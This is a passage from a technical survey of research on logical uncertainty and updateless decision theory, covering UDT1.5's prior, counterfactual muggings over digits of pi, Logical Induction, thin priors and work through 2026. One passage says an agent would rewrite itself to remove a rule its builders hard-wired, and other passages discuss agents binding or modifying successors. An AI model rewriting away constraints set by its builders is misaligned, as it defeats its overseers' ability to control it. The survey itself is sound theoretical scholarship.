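If the digit of pi is odd, the even theory is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement, including "if A runs the paying program, then U()=1,000,000". A proof that uses the contradiction has to establish it first. If the direct proof of what paying yields takes 1,000 bits and the shortest proof of a contradiction takes a million, the absurd implications get almost no weight. But if the false axiom is 1+1=3, absurd proofs are about as short as direct ones and the expected values are meaningless. So the prior has to exclude theories with easy contradictions, which partly answers Wei Dai's question about whether to honour bargains over 1+1=2. What counts as easy depends on the decision, though. If the world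 is so complicated that the direct proofs take two million bits, the same digit no longer works as a coin.

The order of operations in step 2 causes a more serious difficulty. The algorithm first mixes the theories, then keeps only the proofs about program B. A theory in which those proofs are shorter supplies more of them, so its effective weight goes up.

Go back to the mugging and let a proof of n bits have weight 2^−n. Suppose the even theory's proof that paying costs $100 is 10 bits shorter than the odd theory's proof that paying earns $10,000. The even theory then counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much, and the value of paying becomes

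(1,024 × −$100 + $10,000) ÷ 1,025 ≈ −$90.

The agent refuses to pay. A gap of 7 bits is enough to make the value negative, and a gap in this direction is likely. In the even theory the agent just hands over the money, but in the odd theory the proof also has to show that Omega predicts payment.

The straight bet can go wrong in the same way. If the even theory's proof about accepting blindly is 10 bits shorter than the odd theory's, accepting blindly appears to be worth about $99.81. If the proofs about the calculating program have equal lengths, that program is still worth $50, so the agent bets without calculating.

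Slepnev claims success only "given a suitable prior", but changing the prior does not fix this in general. In the mugging, weighting the odd theory 1,024 times as heavily would restore the value of paying. However, the length gap can differ between programs, even within a single decision.

A simple repair is to work out the probabilities for each program within each theory, then average them across theories using the prior weights. As long as the direct proofs dominate within each theory, paying is worth $4,950 and calculating before the bet is worth $50, whatever the gap between the theories. However, the agent now needs a proof about every program from every theory on its list. The original method leaves out a theory that has no proof of what a program leads to, but the repaired method can't compute the average without a value from that theory.

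## From the notes to Logical Induction and after, 2014 to 2026

UDT1.5 needed a prior that stays ignorant, but most later work on logical uncertainty aimed at reasoners that learn. One example is Christiano's next report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, which MIRI released in June 2014. It gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as evidence comes in, with weaker consistency requirements to suit a reasoner with limited computing power. Christiano also treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what people can observe, so a physical observation, such as a calculator's display, can be evidence about an abstract fact.

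### The paradox of ignorance

Christiano's report describes a "paradox of ignorance", in which a reasoner that can prove more learns more slowly. The LessWrong post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, by a writer whom commenters call Alexander, describes two reasoners who want to know whether every number passes a certain test. The weak one has to ask about each number, while the strong one can work out the small cases itself.

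As an example with invented numbers, suppose both reasoners start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that every number passes, and think that otherwise each number has an independent 50% chance of passing. The weak reasoner asks about the numbers from 1 to 10 and learns that all of them pass. This result is 1,024 times as likely if every number passes, so the weak reasoner's probability for the general claim rises from 0.1% to about 51%. The strong reasoner gave those ten cases probability 1 from the start, so it learns nothing from the answers and stays at 0.1% until it asks about larger numbers.

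Alexander argued that the strong reasoner may be right, because it knows other reasons why the ten numbers pass, so the general claim has less left to explain. A commenter replied that the other reasons are just the ten calculations. Nobody picked the numbers to mislead, so the results should still count in favour of the general claim. Another commenter noted that you can't make the ten cases certain and leave the general claim at 0.1% without changing how strongly the cases bear on it. The strong reasoner doesn't think it should learn from the cases, which looks like a fault in its prior.

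In Demski's formulation of the problem, a proof from an outside theorem prover changes the reasoner's beliefs in a way that the reasoner's own proof of the same statement does not.

### A prior that learns from proofs

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* is the clearest direct successor to the 2013 notes. Demski had been writing about logical counterfactuals when a commenter pointed out that Slepnev and Christiano had already described a very similar idea. Demski shared their aim of judging policies by a prior that is ignorant of logic, but he wasn't convinced that the workshop's prior had the properties needed for that. He states what a better prior should do and constructs one that does part of it, but he doesn't show where the workshop's prior fails.

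Demski also recalls an argument by Garrabrant for paying in the mugging. Omega predicts you by simulating you, and it may feed the simulation a false value for the digit. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, so you can't trust your own logic and should follow the policy you would have endorsed in advance. This would explain how P could "verify" an even digit when the digit is odd. Demski wondered how much the argument depends on the details of Omega's simulation.

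Demski wanted the agent's probabilities for the sentences in a finite set to add up to 1 once it learns that PA proves that exactly one of them is true. If the set contains only "the digit is odd", learning that PA proves this sentence should raise its probability to 1. Demski calls this a *naturalistic* update because the source of the proof makes no difference. The agent treats its own theorem prover like any other computer running the same logic, which removes the paradox of ignorance as Demski understood it.

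To construct the prior, you draw random sentences as in Demski's 2012 prior, but check their consistency differently. You replace the arithmetical content of each sentence with letters, leaving only words like "and" and "not" and the phrase "PA proves that". You then look for a contradiction in GLS, a logic that contains every true general principle about what PA can prove, including "if PA proves A, then A". A computer can settle any question in GLS, so the check finds every contradiction of this kind.

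Here "odd" means "not even". The check treats "the digit is even" as just a letter with no connection to the calculation of pi, so a theory can contain it along with the axioms of arithmetic used in that calculation. But no theory can contain both "the digit is even" and "PA proves that the digit is odd". Updating on a proof that the digit is odd therefore eliminates every theory that contains "the digit is even", whereas those theories keep their weight if the agent judges its policy by the original prior.

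The procedure also avoids the dead ends of the workshop's first attempt. GLS includes the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", with no limit on the length of proofs, so a theory that can accept neither A nor not-A was already inconsistent. However, the procedure shares a weakness with the second attempt that Demski does not discuss. If a theory contained every axiom of PA and every logical rule for "all" and "some", each step of the calculation would follow and the digit would be odd. A theory with an even digit must therefore deny one of those axioms or rules, and the order of the random draws determines which.

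Demski proved that a computer can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy, that they obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that they have the naturalistic update. There is no proof that they settle on anything coherent as the agent learns more theorems. Demski also suggested extra rules to make a statement less likely after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof, but did not show that a computer could still carry out the check. The decision theory is only a sketch along the lines of UDT1.5. Demski wanted the agent to act like an ordinary learning agent wherever impossible worlds don't affect the outcome, but did not prove that it would.

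A commenter who was "not too attached" to the UDT1.5 prior welcomed the attempt, but found it suspicious that Demski updates on a statement's provability rather than its truth. Demski replied that an agent judging by this prior doesn't automatically trust what its future self will prove, so if its builders had hard-wired it to treat each proved statement as true, it would rewrite itself to remove the rule.

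### Beliefs as market prices

Meanwhile, MIRI's main work on logical uncertainty took another direction. The researchers wanted a reasoner to respect logical relations between statements before it could prove either of them, and to match statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* summed up a year of research in which they could get either property but found it difficult to get both at once.

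In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues obtained both from a single condition. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% on day n means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

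This weakens an older requirement for rationality, that nobody should be able to offer you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. A reasoner who doesn't know every theorem can't meet that requirement, because someone who has done a longer calculation can always find a winning bet. Under the new condition, the reasoner only has to be protected against traders with limited computing power.

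Suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stays at 20 cents for large n. A trader can sell one share for each n, collect 20 cents per share and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. These profits would grow without limit, so the price can't stay at 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if late digits are hard to predict, the probability of a 7 approaches 10%.

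For the same reason, the prices come to reflect logical relations between statements. Suppose one statement is that a long-running program outputs 0 and another is that it outputs 1. If both cost 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and owe at most $1. A logical inductor learns to avoid such patterns of mispricing, often long before anyone could run the programs. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. In the limit, its beliefs are fully consistent and every theorem has probability 1.

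Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, most of its guarantees are about the long run, and it does not make decisions. In reviewing earlier ideas, they cite Christiano's 2014 report as one way of relaxing the laws of probability until a proof is found. They credit Demski's 2012 prior with the first formal requirement that a reasoner give positive probability to a whole theory such as PA. These citations show that *Logical Induction* and the notes draw on some of the same earlier work and involve some of the same people, but they don't show that one came from the other.

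### Facts that the traders already know

A logical inductor's self-trust is what makes it unsuitable for the mugging. Suppose the digit is even, and the price of "the digit is odd" is 50 cents on day 100. At that price, paying is worth $4,950. By day 10,000 the traders have calculated the digit and the price has fallen to a tenth of a cent. Paying is now worth

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90.

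The agent refuses, although on day 100 it would have written a successor that pays.

An agent made to keep using an early day's prices would be relying on a logical inductor's early beliefs, which may be almost anything because the inductor's guarantees concern the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this early "prior" terrible in *Understanding Trust*. A policy that looks best by its prices may be best only by accident.

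Another option is to take the latest prices and work out what they would be if the digit were odd. Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* why this fails too. Traders do their own calculations to make better trades, so prices come to reflect facts that the agent never explicitly updated on. Once traders have calculated that the digit is even, there is no separate piece of evidence to set aside, and so no reasonable way to get from the market what prices would have been had the calculation come out odd.

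Benson-Tilsen also describes the conflict as a change of goals. An agent that is unsure of the digit will accept a loss in one world for a gain in another. Once it has calculated the digit, it stops caring about one of those worlds. The agent therefore wants different things before and after the calculation, even if its utility function stays the same, and beforehand it has a reason to bind its later self.

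The solution would be a *thin* logical prior, a name that Benson-Tilsen credits to Jessica Taylor. Computing such a prior more precisely should not make additional mathematical facts count against any world. The prior should still contain enough information to predict what different policies lead to, and the agent should be able to use the results of later calculations. Some facts may be built in from the start, but the agent then won't pay in muggings based on them. This is close to the 2012 suggestion that an AI should keep bargains only over facts its programmers didn't know.

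UDT1.5 meets the first requirement because its weights never change. It meets the second less clearly, since incidental differences in proof length can distort its estimate of a policy's results.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a "small" one, an idea attributed to Christiano. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to choose all its later calculations. The resulting agent is probably stable, but one can say little about it except that it does whatever looked best when it computed those beliefs.

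A commenter thought the hidden learning deserved study apart from decision theory. Some traders might have their own aims and deliberately predict badly to influence whoever relies on the market. At finite times, the market's prices might therefore be untrustworthy even on questions it has had plenty of time to process.

### Attempts to stay Bayesian

Others looked for an ordinary probability distribution that could do what logical inductors do. The researcher Sam Eisenstat had modified Demski's 2012 prior to check only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which lets a computer approximate any probability within a time known in advance. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel wanted such a prior to discover further rules by itself, and used random programs as candidate rules. Each program accepts or rejects a growing list of sentences. It drops out if it runs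 too long, rejects the list so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation.

Appel hoped that true rules would survive, then noticed that a good rule against certain contradictions can reject both a sentence and its negation. The workshop's first attempt had run into the same problem, in which the prior would assign a probability near 1 that the rule would one day stop applying.

Slepnev proposed a simpler approach in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, which he posted as cousin_it in February 2018. It uses the universal prior, a standard distribution over bit sequences that favours those a short program can predict. You number all the sentences of PA and let the Nth bit be 1 if PA proves sentence N and 0 if PA disproves it. You then search for proofs in order of length and update the prior on each bit as you find it. Slepnev expected the prior to learn every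 computable pattern among the bits far faster than the proof search itself.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked what result this relied on. A 2011 theorem covers simple regularities, such as every even-numbered bit being 1, but not general relations between bits. Slepnev had assumed that if a hypothesis has positive probability and the data always agree with it, its probability must rise to 1. He then found a counterexample using an equal mixture of two predictors. One predicts that even-numbered bits are 0 and odd-numbered bits are random, and the other predicts the reverse. If every observed bit is 0, the probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first bit, returns to 1/2 after the second, and keeps alternating between these values forever.

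This refutes the assumption but not the proposal, because the mixture is not the universal prior. Slepnev did not expect the universal prior to behave the same way, but he had no proof and retracted the claim. Wei Dai's objection in the same thread is more damaging. A short program could search all proofs up to some enormous length, print the right bit wherever it finds an answer, and toss a coin otherwise. It would fit all the data perfectly, so the updated prior would consist almost entirely of such programs, which are useless as a model of reasoning with limited resources.

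Even if the proposal had worked, a reasoner using it would not have paid in the mugging. The proposal forces the probability of every provable sentence to 1, so this reasoner, too, would have learned the digit.

### Updatelessness since 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) wrote that he was no longer sure that UDT, the theory he had started, was on the right track. His list of unsolved problems included logical updatelessness, an obvious idea that nobody knew how to make work. A commenter objected that their own research had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, though not for any of its old formal versions. Wei Dai still considered most of the problems "wide open".

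That year he also illustrated the problem in a comment on an old thread under *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by cousin_it. Two players each write down a share of $10, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than $10. The weaker player expects a powerful opponent to simulate them, learn their demand and settle for the rest, so they demand $9. The opponent does worse because it works out a mathematical fact, the output of the weaker player's reasoning, and adapts to it. It seems that the opponent should have ignored this fact, but Wei Dai said that how to do so without causing other problems was also an open question.

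*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent can also ignore too much of what it has learned. Suppose Omega comes back every week, forever, with a mugging based on the same digit of pi. The hundredth offer is as good as the first under the original prior, so a UDT agent keeps paying for the sake of a world it has long known to be impossible. Demski considers a rule under which the agent judges its policy by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time gradually moves forward, so the agent would pay for a while and then stop.

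An imagined critic in the essay gives a version of the successor argument, saying that an agent that will update later has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its prior, but a prior broad enough to learn from contains a lot of nonsense, and a sensible agent would not want to be bound by all of it. Demski also knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose not to rewrite itself.

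A commenter on the essay, writing no later than December 2025, goes further and argues that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn. The commenter proposes being updateless about physics while learning about logic, which is the reverse of Slepnev's conclusion in 2012. An agent built this way would refuse to pay once it had learned the digit.

*Understanding Trust*, published in March 2025, proves a theorem of the missing kind for an idealized agent. If outcomes depend only on what an agent does and not on how it decides, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because some other policy always produces the same behaviour without self-modification. The proof assumes that the agent can choose its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues also prove a version for Wei Dai's original UDT, under strong assumptions about how well the agent can judge its own future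 decisions. They offer only conjectures for agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

Their most useful contribution to Slepnev's problem is a mugging with evidence. Omega uses a biased coin and lets you watch some practice tosses first. If you lose the real toss, Omega asks you for $10, and if you win, you can get $100. In one version, Omega considers what you would do after the practice tosses you saw, so you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, so you should ignore the ones you did see. By analogy, whether to set aside a calculation of pi would depend on whether Omega's model of you takes the calculation into account, which is what Jonii and Nesov had disagreed about in 2013.

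Making this precise for mathematics requires saying what counts as an observation. *Understanding Trust* proposes the agent's entire list of beliefs. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements on any given day, and a statement listing all those prices is far longer than any statement on the list. Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction assigns prices to these longer statements so that each day's changes follow from learning the new price list. His conditions are loose enough that the agent can be certain every day that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, in which case any actual change has probability zero.

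Demski's most recent proposal replaces the fixed prior with a bargain between possible worlds. In a toy example from the 2024 essay, you have $500 and Omega will make five offers based on the same toss. You accept the number of offers that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two worlds. Accepting two gives $20,500 × $300 = 6,150,000, while accepting three gives $30,500 × $200 = 6,100,000, so you accept two.

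Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, develops this into a decision rule and credits a discussion with cousin_it as a particular inspiration. The rule takes what an updating agent would do as a baseline and selects the policy that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gains over that baseline. This changes the answer to the original puzzle if each world counts as a separate hypothesis. The agent refuses to pay, because paying would leave the world with the lost toss $100 below its baseline, and nothing in the other world could make up for that loss. The rule also breaks down if the goals under two hypotheses are exactly opposed, because no policy can produce gains under both, so the product can never be positive.

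LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited on 26 May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.
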